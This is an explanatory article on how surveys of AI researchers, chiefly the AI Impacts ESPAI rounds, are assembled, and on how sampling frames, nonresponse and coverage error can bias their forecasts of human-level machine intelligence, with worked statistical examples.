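# Nonresponse, sampling frames and representativeness in surveys of AI researchers

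## How surveys of AI researchers are put together

In surveys of AI researchers, people who work on artificial intelligence estimate when machines will reach given levels of ability and how good or bad the results will be for humanity. The best-known question is when machines will outdo humans at everything. Nobody can yet check the answers against events, so for now they are mostly evidence of what researchers believe, and how good that evidence is depends on who answered. The organisers can invite only people they find on some list, usually people who published at a few conferences, and most of those invited do not reply. If those who reply think differently from those who do not, or if the list leaves out an important part of the field, the published average will be inaccurate, however carefully the questions are worded.

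AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The four rounds had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents, according to the project's report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Other groups have put similar questions to experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the ESPAI alongside a survey by Müller and Bostrom and a standing panel at the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the review, the strength of such surveys is that respondents know the technical work at first hand. One weakness it lists is selection, since researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented.

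The 2023 ESPAI is a good worked example because its organisers published a count of people at almost every stage between the first list of names and the last question.

### What the respondents forecast

The two most important milestones are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The questionnaire defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL as the point when the same holds for every occupation. For both, the organisers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs or tasks where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

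*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents in the 2023 round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, and a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. The fourth round went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Its 50% dates were earlier, at 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

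The 69-year gap between the two dates for 2023 is odd, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also reached the FAOL question after forecasting the automation of four particular occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and naming one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The gap is a useful comparison when judging how much a skewed sample could distort the results, since a change of wording alone may move the answer by decades.

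### From single answers to one curve

No respondent wrote down "2047" on behalf of the field. Each person asked about HLMI gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years until each. The other half received fixed horizons (10, 20 and 40 years) and supplied the probability that HLMI would be feasible by then. The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, which gives a smooth curve F(t) that starts at zero and climbs towards 100% as the years t go by. The aggregate forecast is the plain average of all the curves, year by year:

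F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F̄(t) reaches 50%. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, their average for 2047 is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the 2047 figure a median estimate, which is slightly imprecise because the figure is the midpoint of an average curve and can differ from the median of the respondents' own midpoints. Respondents who expect HLMI never to arrive also lower the average. The analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, so anyone who gave that answer throughout has a curve that stays near zero for centuries. If a tenth of the sample answered that way, the rest would have to average about 56% before the aggregate reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of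 AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

### From a list of names to a set of answers

The 2023 counts come from Grace and colleagues and the project's summary page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 | |
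| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

Survey designers first decide whom the survey is meant to describe, a group statisticians call the target population. For the ESPAI, this could be everyone who does AI research or only those who publish at leading venues, and the choice affects how to read every result. Grace and colleagues refer to researchers who had published in top-tier venues. Press reports tend to shorten this to "AI researchers". Portfolio does so in its headline, though a note on method later in the article warns that the sample does not represent the whole industry.

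The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers invite people. In 2023 it held the authors who had published during 2022 at any of six venues, five conferences and one journal. Coverage error occurs when the frame does not match the target population. The list may leave people out. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably too few in the 2024 sample, according to the survey's authors as Portfolio reports them, because those companies publish less and less at the venues that supplied the names. The list may also include people who do not belong. In the 2024 round AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, but kept only 1,580 after removing almost a quarter that came from people it had invited by mistake.

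The next two losses in the 2023 chain are of the same kind, because these people had no say in whether they took part. The team found no address for about 1,700 authors, and invitations to another 1,607 bounced or failed. Whether their absence matters depends on how they differ from the rest. For instance, an author who has left a university for a company may be harder to trace than one who has stayed.

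Unit nonresponse occurs when a person receives an invitation but does not take the survey. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15,189 never opened the survey, which is nearly four fifths of everyone lost between the first list and the last question. Another 492 opened it but left without answering anything. They also count as unit nonresponse, although they had seen some of the questions before deciding not to answer.

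The response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number invited. AI Impacts reports a rate of 15%, from 2,778 responses to 18,459 invitations. Dividing by all 20,066 addresses, including the dead ones, gives 14%, so a response rate is hard to interpret without knowing which addresses were counted.

Item nonresponse occurs when a person takes the survey but skips a question or stops before reaching it. It was low in 2023, when all but 128 of the 2,778 respondents finished, which appears to mean that they saw the last question. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. A smaller share of respondents reached the end in 2022, 536 of 738 (73%).

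Grace and colleagues also discarded some answers, which affects an average in the same way as respondents skipping the question. They excluded incomplete and non-numerical forecasts, as well as those in which the probability fell as time went on, which is logically impossible. These exclusions came to at most about 1,360 of 17,793 answers on timing, or just under 8%.

### Errors that shrink with size and errors that do not

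The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and its authors believed it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. A large sample reduces random sampling error, but not bias from nonresponse or an unrepresentative sampling frame.

Random sampling error is the variation that comes from chance in who is drawn. If the organisers drew a second random sample, its average would differ slightly from the first, and the typical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The HLMI forecast rested on 461 answers in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, about 3.7 times as many, so its random error should have fallen by nearly half if opinions were equally spread in both years. For a percentage near 50%, the usual 95% margin falls from about 4.6 points either way to about 2.4. In Grace and colleagues' chart of the HLMI forecast, the band around the 2023 curve is visibly narrower than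 the one around the 2022 curve. They attribute this to the larger number of answers, not to greater agreement among respondents.

Surveying more people does not by itself reduce coverage error or nonresponse bias (the gap between the average answer of those who replied and that of everyone invited). For example, if half of all researchers expect HLMI in 20 years and half expect it in 40, the true average is 30. If the first half is twice as likely to reply, the average among respondents will be about 27 years, whether 300 people reply or 30,000. The larger survey gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Likewise, inviting more conference authors does not reach people who never publish at conferences.

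In 2022 AI Impacts invited a randomly selected half of the authors on its list, because it was sharing the addresses with another survey. In 2023 it invited every author whose address it could find, with no random selection, and the 2,778 respondents are those who chose to answer. Grace and colleagues correctly describe the narrow band on their chart as confidence about the views of the average respondent, and it does not measure the views of the 85% who did not answer.

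### Why some questions have few answers

To keep the 2023 survey short while covering many topics, the organisers showed most questions to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. This is why the results include 1,714 answers on HLMI, 774 on FAOL and only about 250 on each of the 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. The low counts don't mean that most respondents skipped most questions. Some people received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. Each respondent got four of the 39 tasks, so about 285 people were asked about each task, some of whom skipped the question or gave an unusable answer.

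The questions on human extinction, which have caused the most confusion, came in three versions that went to different respondents. One version, answered by 655 people (under a quarter of respondents), asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, within the next 100 years. Another 1,321 people answered a version without the time limit, and 661 answered one about humans failing to control advanced AI. Together, the three versions were answered by 2,637 people, or 95% of respondents. A separate question, on how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be, went to all respondents and received 2,704 answers.

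Randomly assigning questions to respondents makes each figure less precise. With 250 answers, the margin of error on a simple percentage is about 6 points either way, compared with 2 points for the full 2,778. It does not bias the answers, because chance decided who saw which question. Grace writes in the FAQ that the smaller pool for each question is "an unbiased sample of the larger population", which is true if that population means the people who took the survey. Any skew among the respondents as a whole carries over to the subset.

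Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable than the forecasts themselves. The group asked for probabilities at fixed horizons gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, while the group asked for years at fixed probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 17 years. Because respondents were assigned at random, a difference this large must come almost entirely from the form of the question. Nonresponse could still have made both figures too early or too late.

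## How missing answers distort an estimate

Nonresponse shifts an average only when the people who reply differ, on the question asked, from the people who do not. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 expect human-level AI to arrive early and 600 do not. The organisers invite all of them, so there is no coverage error. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the survey has 80 respondents from the first and 60 from the second, a response rate of 14%. The organisers would report that 57% of respondents (80 of 140) expect early human-level AI, when the true figure for the field is 40%.

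### The gap between those who answer and those who do not

The simplest way to analyse this treats each person as fixed in advance, either someone who will answer or someone who will not. If m is the share who will not, the average for everyone is a mixture of two averages:

average of all = (1 − m) × average of respondents + m × average of non-respondents

Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the nonresponse bias:

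bias = m × (average of respondents − average of non-respondents)

In the example, m is 0.86 because 860 of the 1,000 did not answer. Of those 860, 320 (37%) expect early human-level AI. The gap between respondents and non-respondents is 19.9 points, so the bias is 0.86 × 19.9 = 17.1 points.

The organisers of a real survey know m but not what the non-respondents think, so they cannot calculate the bias this way. A lower m also does not guarantee a smaller bias, because the gap usually changes when more people answer. Suppose both response rates double, to 40% and 20%. There are now 280 respondents, and 160 of them expect early AI, which is still 57%. The nonresponse share has fallen to 0.72. But because the early group responds at a higher rate, only 33% of the remaining non-respondents expect early AI, and the gap has grown to 23.8 points. The bias is 0.72 × 23.8 = 17.1 points, the same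 as before.

### Unequal chances of answering

A second formula avoids this trap by giving each person a response propensity, meaning a probability of answering if invited. Flores Cervantes (2016), in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments*, traces it to work that the Dutch statistician Jelke Bethlehem published in 1988. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, sets it out again. Each person counts in the respondents' average in proportion to their propensity p, so if Y is the person's opinion (1 for "early", 0 otherwise), the expected average among respondents is roughly the mean of p × Y divided by the mean of p. Subtracting the true mean of Y leaves

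bias ≈ covariance of p and Y / mean of p

The covariance is the mean of p × Y minus the mean of p times the mean of Y. It is positive when people with a high p also tend to have a high Y. In the example, the mean of p × Y is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the product of the two means is 0.14 × 0.40 = 0.056. The covariance is therefore 0.024, and dividing it by 0.14 gives 0.171, the same 17.1 points as before.

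Here are some variations on the example, in which only the two groups' response rates change.

| Early group answers at | Others answer at | Respondents | Share expecting early AI | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 140 | 57% | +17 points |
| 40% | 20% | 280 | 57% | +17 points |
| 100% | 50% | 700 | 57% | +17 points |
| 5% | 5% | 50 | 40% | none |

An estimate can be exactly as wrong with a response rate of 70% as with 14%, and it can be right, apart from random error, with a response rate of 5%. Bethlehem's statement that "low response rates will lead to large biases" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It holds if the response propensities, meaning each person's probability of responding, stay equally spread out while their mean falls. A few lines later he adds that the spread of the propensities and their correlation with the answer matter just as much.

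The spread of the propensities relative to their mean, called the coefficient of variation, is the same in the first three rows. Flores Cervantes writes the bias in terms of this ratio and notes that very uneven propensities can produce a large bias even when they correlate only weakly with opinion. For a yes-or-no opinion, the odds among respondents are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' response rates. The true odds here are 400 to 600 and the early group is twice as likely to answer, so the odds among respondents are 800 to 600, and the early group makes up 57% of respondents.

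In the same example, reminders could improve the estimate slightly or make it worse. If each person were as likely to answer a second email as the first, the early group's overall response rate would rise from 20% to 36% and the others' from 10% to 19%. The organisers would then have 258 replies, and the estimate would improve only slightly, from 57% to 56%. Flores Cervantes points out that the chance of a reply probably falls after each attempt, and that some people will never answer. The estimate would get worse if reminders worked mainly on people who already cared. If the early group's rate rose to 36% and the others' stayed at 10%, the overall response rate would rise from 14% to 20%, and the estimate would rise from 57% to 71%.

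Something like this can happen by design. According to *Science and survey management*, the sixth cycle of the US National Survey of Family Growth focused its late effort on areas with many people still to interview and on people likely to agree. That tends to enlarge the sample and lower the cost of each interview, but it need not make the sample more representative.

### What a skewed sample is worth

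Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, works with what people actually did and leaves out their propensities. Take a whole population and mark each person 1 if they answered and 0 if they did not. The correlation between this mark and their opinion is the data defect correlation, written ρ. If f is the fraction of the population who answered and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, then

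error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

This identity is exact regardless of why people answered, provided that those who answered gave their real opinion. In the example, ρ is 0.14 (the resemblance to the 14% response rate is a coincidence), the square root is 2.48 and σ is 0.49, so their product is 0.17.

A correlation of 0.14 would count as weak in most social science, but it does a great deal of damage here. To show how much, Meng asks how large a truly random sample would have to be to have the same expected squared error. The answer, the effective sample size, is approximately

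f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

The effective sample size for the invented survey is about 8. A random sample of 8 researchers would have a standard error of about 17 points, which matches the error in the 140 replies. The random sample would be about as likely to come out too low as too high, whereas the 140 replies will lean towards early dates each time the organisers repeat the survey. Doubling both response rates gives 280 replies but raises ρ to 0.22, so the effective sample size is still about 8.

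Meng's real example is the 2016 US presidential election. He compared stated support for Donald Trump in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of voters, with the actual vote. This gave a data defect correlation of about −0.005, meaning Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of all eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

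Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true figure. It can't be calculated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample answered. He suggests borrowing plausible values from similar surveys whose true figures later became known. Surveys of AI researchers have no obvious comparable event. The arrival of human-level AI would show which forecasts were right, but not what the non-respondents had believed.

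In the invented survey, the usual 95% interval, which allows only for sampling error, runs from 49% to 65% and so misses the true figure of 40%. More replies of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. As Meng puts it, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), explains why this is hard to accept. A sample of 99% of a population has almost no error even if it is somewhat skewed, so people naturally assume that a sample gets steadily better as it grows towards that size. In practice, a larger sample does little to offset even a small bias until it includes nearly everyone.

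### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski instead asks what the true figure could be without assuming anything about the people who did not answer. In the invented survey, 80 of the 1,000 researchers are known to expect early human-level AI. If none of the 860 non-respondents do, the true share is 8%. If all of them do, it is 94%. Every value in between is consistent with the data. The interval is 86 points wide, which equals the nonresponse rate, so inviting more researchers would not narrow it unless a larger share answered.

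Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, reanalyzed a New York Times/Siena College poll of July 2024. The pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points either way. With no assumptions about the non-respondents, Dominitz and Manski's estimate was 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points, so the poll alone gave almost no information about Trump's share. They recommend reporting the middle of the interval, here 50.1%, because this minimizes the largest possible error.

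It is implausible that 98.6% of voters all support the same candidate, so the next step is to rule out such extreme cases. Dominitz and Manski first assumed that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents favoured Trump, which cut the margin of error to 19.7 points. They also assumed that non-respondents were 0 to 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, which gave an estimate of 49.5% for Trump, with a margin of error of 5.1 points. That assumption alone put Trump, the poll's apparent leader, slightly behind.

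The same happens in the invented survey. If the organisers assume that non-respondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points, they will wrongly conclude that the true share is between 49% and 66%. If they allow 20 points, the interval runs from 40% to 74% and only just includes the true share. The bounds are only as reliable as the assumption, but readers can see the assumption and disagree with it.

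The usual remedy is weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known features of the population. Weighting also rests on an assumption, that respondents and non-respondents with the same features hold the same opinions. Suppose that half of the 1,000 researchers are professors and half are students, and that opinions and response rates are the same in both halves. The 140 replies then come from 70 professors and 70 students. The sample already matches the field on rank, so weighting by rank leaves the estimate at 57%. Dominitz and Manski show that if one knows nothing about non-respondents, background information of this kind does not narrow the worst-case interval at all.

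Bounds of this kind suit questions whose answers have limits, such as a share or a probability. They can't be used on an average number of years, because a single non-respondent might say ten thousand years or never. The aggregate forecast is an average of probabilities, so the method can be applied to it year by year. Bethlehem gives a different limit, which covers any kind of answer. The bias can be no larger than σ × √(1/p̄ − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of answers across the whole population and p̄ is the mean propensity to respond. With a response rate of 60%, the limit is 0.8 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, it is 8.6 standard deviations. However, the organisers know σ only for the people who answered.

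Both limits tighten as more people answer. Doubling the response rates in the example would reduce the worst-case width from 86 points to 72, but the actual bias would stay at 17 points. A large bias is therefore possible when the response rate is low, but a low rate does not prove that there is one.

### Whether low response has meant large bias

Two reviews by the survey methodologist Robert Groves have shaped most of the discussion of how often surveys with low response rates are badly biased. Groves (2006) and Groves and Peytcheva (2008) collected studies that had some way of knowing what non-respondents would have answered. *Against All Odds*, a paper on how random samples hold up as response falls, reports that both reviews found the nonresponse rate to be a poor guide to the average level of bias. The later, larger review covered 959 estimates from 59 surveys, and *Response Rates and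 Responsive Design* (2017) reports that it found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias of its estimates.

The formulas make this less surprising. The 59 surveys supplied an average of about 16 estimates each, and all the estimates from one survey have roughly the same response rate. Their biases can still differ widely, since each depends on how closely that answer is related to the decision to take part. The correlation between response rate and bias across all 959 estimates will look weak if much of the variation in bias is between questions in the same survey.

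Brick and Tourangeau later reanalysed the same data. *Response Rates and Responsive Design* reports that they treated the 959 estimates as 59 clusters and gave each survey a single score combining all its biases, so that they could compare surveys with one another. Their results depended somewhat on how they built the score, for example on whether they used a simple or a weighted mean. This seems a good reason not to treat the original finding as strong evidence in either direction. Response rates have also been falling for decades. Dominitz and Manski cite a drop from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016 for telephone polls of the kind conducted for the Pew Research Center, so reviews from 2006 and 2008 may not apply to surveys in which only one person in seven replies.

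In a review of the evidence, the U.S. National Academies found no proof that efforts to raise response automatically reduce bias. They thought extraordinary efforts might even increase the bias of some estimates, as in the case above where reminders reach only interested people.

The Pew Research Center found that the error in telephone polls with low response rates varied widely by topic. The polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year by about 16 points. They also overstated volunteering, but had little error on party allegiance and religious affiliation. Because error can vary this much between questions in the same poll, its response rate can't be used to identify which estimates are wrong.

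Volunteering is the best understood case. Abraham, Helms and Presser, in *How Social Processes Distort Measurement*, noticed that American estimates of volunteering varied greatly from survey to survey and did not show the decline over time found in other measures of social life. They argue that people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with lower response rates tend to contain a larger share of volunteers. If response rates fall over the years, volunteers become more overrepresented, which could hide a real decline in volunteering. Here the bias does grow as the response rate falls, because volunteering and answering a survey both depend on a willingness to give up time for nothing.

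### Interest in the topic

For a survey about AI, the more obvious worry is that people answer because they find the subject interesting. According to leverage-salience theory, the main account of this, people weigh up several features of a request, such as the topic, the payment, the length and who is asking. Each feature encourages or discourages a given person to some degree (its leverage), and has more effect if the invitation draws attention to it (its salience). An email mostly about the future of AI will therefore appeal most to people who care about that topic. Offering a payment gives others a reason to reply.

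*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (Groves, Presser and Dipko, 2004) tested the theory's predictions that people cooperate more often when the topic interests them, that money weakens this tendency, and that the tendency affects the survey's key results. The experiment used five survey topics, five populations and two levels of incentive. The researchers chose populations with known attributes related to the topics, so they could tell in advance who was likely to be interested. A survey question about interest would have measured it only among those who replied.

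If a payment in the invented survey adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of answering, the early group answers at 30% and the others at 20%. Each group then sends 120 replies, and the estimate falls to 50%, closer to the truth, because the ratio of the groups' response rates drops from 2 to 1.5. If the payment instead doubled everyone's chance of answering, the ratio and the bias would not change.

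Later researchers have mostly accepted the first prediction. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites Groves and colleagues for the view that interest in a topic makes people more likely to take part. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, mentions a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called an interesting topic an important or very important reason to take part in a survey. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 2,000 had agreed to take a survey and people's stated reasons may not match what they do. Keusch also cites a 1997 study by Tuten that is more relevant to surveys sent by email. It found that interest in a topic named in the subject line strongly affected whether people opened the message or deleted it unread.

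When response depends on interest in a topic rather than on a particular view of it, some results are biased and others are not. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI within ten years, 200 expect it never to arrive, and the other 600 are somewhere in between. If the 400 with strong views respond at a rate of 20% and the rest at 10%, the organisers receive 40 replies from each extreme and 60 from the middle. Each extreme then makes up 29% of the sample instead of 20%, so the field looks more divided than it is. The two extremes are still equal in size, so an estimate that depended only on the balance between them would have no bias.

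## Published authors as the group surveyed

The arithmetic of coverage error is much the same as that of nonresponse bias. If u is the share of the target population missing from the list, then

coverage error = u × (average of people on the list − average of people missing from it)

Suppose that a fifth of AI researchers work at companies and publish nothing, and that they give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 70% chance by 2047 while everyone else gives it 50%. The true average is 54%, so a survey of published authors would be 4 points too low even if every author replied. In the 2023 ESPAI, the aggregate forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of 2 points a year. An error of 4 points would put the 50% date about two years too late, or a little more if the curve flattens near its midpoint.

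Organisers know how many invited people did not answer, but nobody knows how many researchers were missing from the invitation list. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that they found no ready-made list of AI researchers to use as a sampling frame. Most large surveys of the field instead count people as researchers if they have authored a paper.

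### From conference programme to mailing list

Survey organisers first choose which venues to count and over what period. The ESPAI counts papers from the calendar year before the survey. If a researcher publishes at the chosen venues one year in four, a one-year list has a 25% chance of including them, and a four-year list always does. Someone who publishes every year is on both lists. A four-year list therefore has a smaller share of prolific authors and more occasional ones, some of whom have since left the field.

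Any such list is also out of date by the time the emails go out. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published during 2022. Their list left out students whose first paper appeared in 2023 and professors who published nothing at those venues in 2022.

The next step is to copy the authors' names from the papers. The ESPAI includes every author, regardless of author order. If a professor writes ten papers, each with a different student, the list gains one professor and ten students. The head of a laboratory and a first-year student have the same weight, which is right if the target population is everyone who does AI research, but less obviously right if the aim is to consult the people who know most.

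Duplicate entries then need merging, because the same person often has papers at more than one venue. The 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues. If that also held for the roughly 21,800 names collected, the separate venue lists would have had about 28,000 entries in total. Grace and colleagues do not explain how they merged the duplicates. Someone who appears under two spellings may get two invitations, which inflates the number invited and gives that person two chances to answer. Two people who share a name may be merged into one entry, so one of them is never invited. Such wrong merges would probably affect Chinese authors most often, since many different Chinese names look identical in Latin letters. That could matter a little for the forecasts, because in the 2023 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI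 11 years earlier than everyone else.

Finally, the organisers need email addresses. In 2023 the team looked for them in the papers themselves, then in other AI papers, then elsewhere, and reached 85% of the names after allowing for bounced emails. On average, the respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. If that average holds for everyone the emails reached, the average for the whole list would be 58% if the other 15% all thought HLMI certain by then, and 42% if they all thought it impossible. If the two groups differed by a more plausible 20 points, the error would be 3 points. No similar limit can be calculated for researchers who were never on the list, because their number is unknown.

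### The lists of 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first ESPAI, which surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The conferences were the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) applied the same rule to the 2018 conferences.

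Zhang and colleagues also recontacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, to see whether they had changed their minds. Of the 84 who replied, the team could match 49 to their earlier forecasts. The matched replies can show how individuals' forecasts changed, but any skew in the 2016 replies carries over, because only people who answered the first survey were recontacted.

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts again surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, this time in 2021. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the number contacted as about 4,271. They were a random half of the full list, so the halving introduced no coverage error.

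In 2023 the organisers kept the two conferences and added four venues:

- the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR)
- the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)
- the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI)
- the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR)

AAAI and IJCAI cover artificial intelligence in general, so adding them brought in specialities that a list of machine learning authors would mostly miss. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,375 (42%) had published at neither NeurIPS nor ICML, but their HLMI forecasts were close to those of the others.

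| Survey | Where the authors had published | When | People contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2015 | 1,634 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2018 | 2,652 |
| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (random half) | 2021 | about 4,271 |
| ESPAI 2023 | six venues | 2022 | 20,066 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | four sections of the arXiv website | January 2020 to February 2024 | 99,516 |

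The first three rows share a selection rule, but it picked out different people. NeurIPS and ICML supplied 1,634 authors for the 2016 survey and about 8,500 for the 2022 survey, counting both halves. Even if every 2015 author had published there again in 2021, they would have made up less than a fifth of the later list, so most of the people on it were new.

### Who is on the lists and who is missing

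The lists include many students and other junior researchers, because most papers have several authors and each counts once. The published figures cover only those who replied, but they are consistent with this. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, and the median career among the 2016 respondents was six years.

How long respondents have worked in the field may not affect their forecast dates much. Grace and colleagues divided the 2023 respondents into four groups by time in the field and found no significant difference in their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence. However, each group had between 36 and 65 people, so the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

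One paper is enough to get on a list, so the lists also include people for whom AI is a sideline. The highly cited researchers who answered in 2016 were mostly in machine learning, but some were statisticians, theoretical computer scientists and neuroscientists. O'Donovan and colleagues asked their respondents how much their jobs involved AI. Three quarters answered "mostly" and another 20% "somewhat", leaving about 5% who answered "slightly" or "not at all". Even a broad list of authors therefore seems to include few people with no real connection to the field, at least among those who reply.

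The most serious gap is company researchers who don't publish. Those who do publish are on the lists, and 21% of the 2016 respondents worked in industry. But there are probably more who don't publish than there used to be, which is why the organisers of the 2024 ESPAI suspect that their sample is short of people from the leading companies. Weighting can't repair this, because it would assume that company researchers who publish hold the same views as those who don't. The ones who don't publish are more likely to have worked with unreleased systems, which could easily affect their forecasts, though it is hard to guess in which direction. They may have seen surprising progress, or they may know better than outsiders where the systems fail.

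None of the six venues specialises in computer vision, language or robotics, so the survey also misses researchers in those subfields unless they publish at one of the six. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the organisers for still not including the two main conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT and AIES. Mitchell had received an invitation herself, though, so leaving out a conference excludes the people who publish only there, not everyone who works on its subject.

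In 2016 the organisers made a similar criticism of their own list, saying it represented machine learning but not artificial intelligence as a whole. To see how much this mattered, they compared their results with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had asked a broader range of people an almost identical HLMI question. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2065 among Walsh's roboticists, 2061 among his AI experts and 2057 among the machine learning authors. Grace and colleagues concluded that their result would hold for experts outside machine learning.

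That seems fair for the subfields Walsh covered. Eight years is small compared with the differences within the 2016 survey, where respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The comparison doesn't help with company researchers who publish nothing, because it did not separate them out.

Because of the regional gap, a list's mix of regions can also matter more than its mix of subjects. By 2023 the gap between the Asian group and all the others had shrunk to 11 years. At that size, replacing a tenth of the list with authors educated in Asia would move the average date by about one year, whereas at the 2016 size it would have moved it by several. Researchers who write only in Chinese or another non-English language are unlikely to be on any of these lists.

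### Lists drawn another way

Some surveys draw on other groups of authors. Michael and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, where much of the research on language models appears. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323. Of these, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This frame suits questions about one field, and it is clear whom it describes. However, the result can't be used to check the ESPAI's dates, because the question did not ask about timing.

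Bao and colleagues (2025) took the names for their survey, which had 2,352 respondents, from Web of Science, a database of academic publications. They contacted only each paper's corresponding author, the person who handles enquiries about it. This leaves out most co-authors, whom the ESPAI includes, and probably produces a list of more senior researchers.

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted a list that reached beyond universities, so they chose arXiv, a website that is popular with researchers in companies and the public sector. Researchers post papers there, usually without waiting for peer review. The team took articles from four sections (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language) submitted between 1 January 2020 and 23 February 2024. These 43,325 articles had 165,226 different authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random.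 They call the method purposive convenience sampling, which means that they chose the pool itself because it suited their purpose and was available, not at random.

The wider list did not produce a sample with many more people from industry. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in companies or the public sector. The 2016 ESPAI used a much narrower list and had 21% from industry, although the categories are not quite the same and some of its respondents worked in both settings. Company researchers may have been better represented on the arXiv list than among those who answered. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that company researchers' views will become harder to collect as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, take over more of the research.

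AI Impacts criticises this survey in its FAQ, writing that O'Donovan and colleagues selected the population themselves and that the selection was "not transparent". The FAQ dates from October 2025, so the criticism must refer to the project's earlier publications, the first of which was the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

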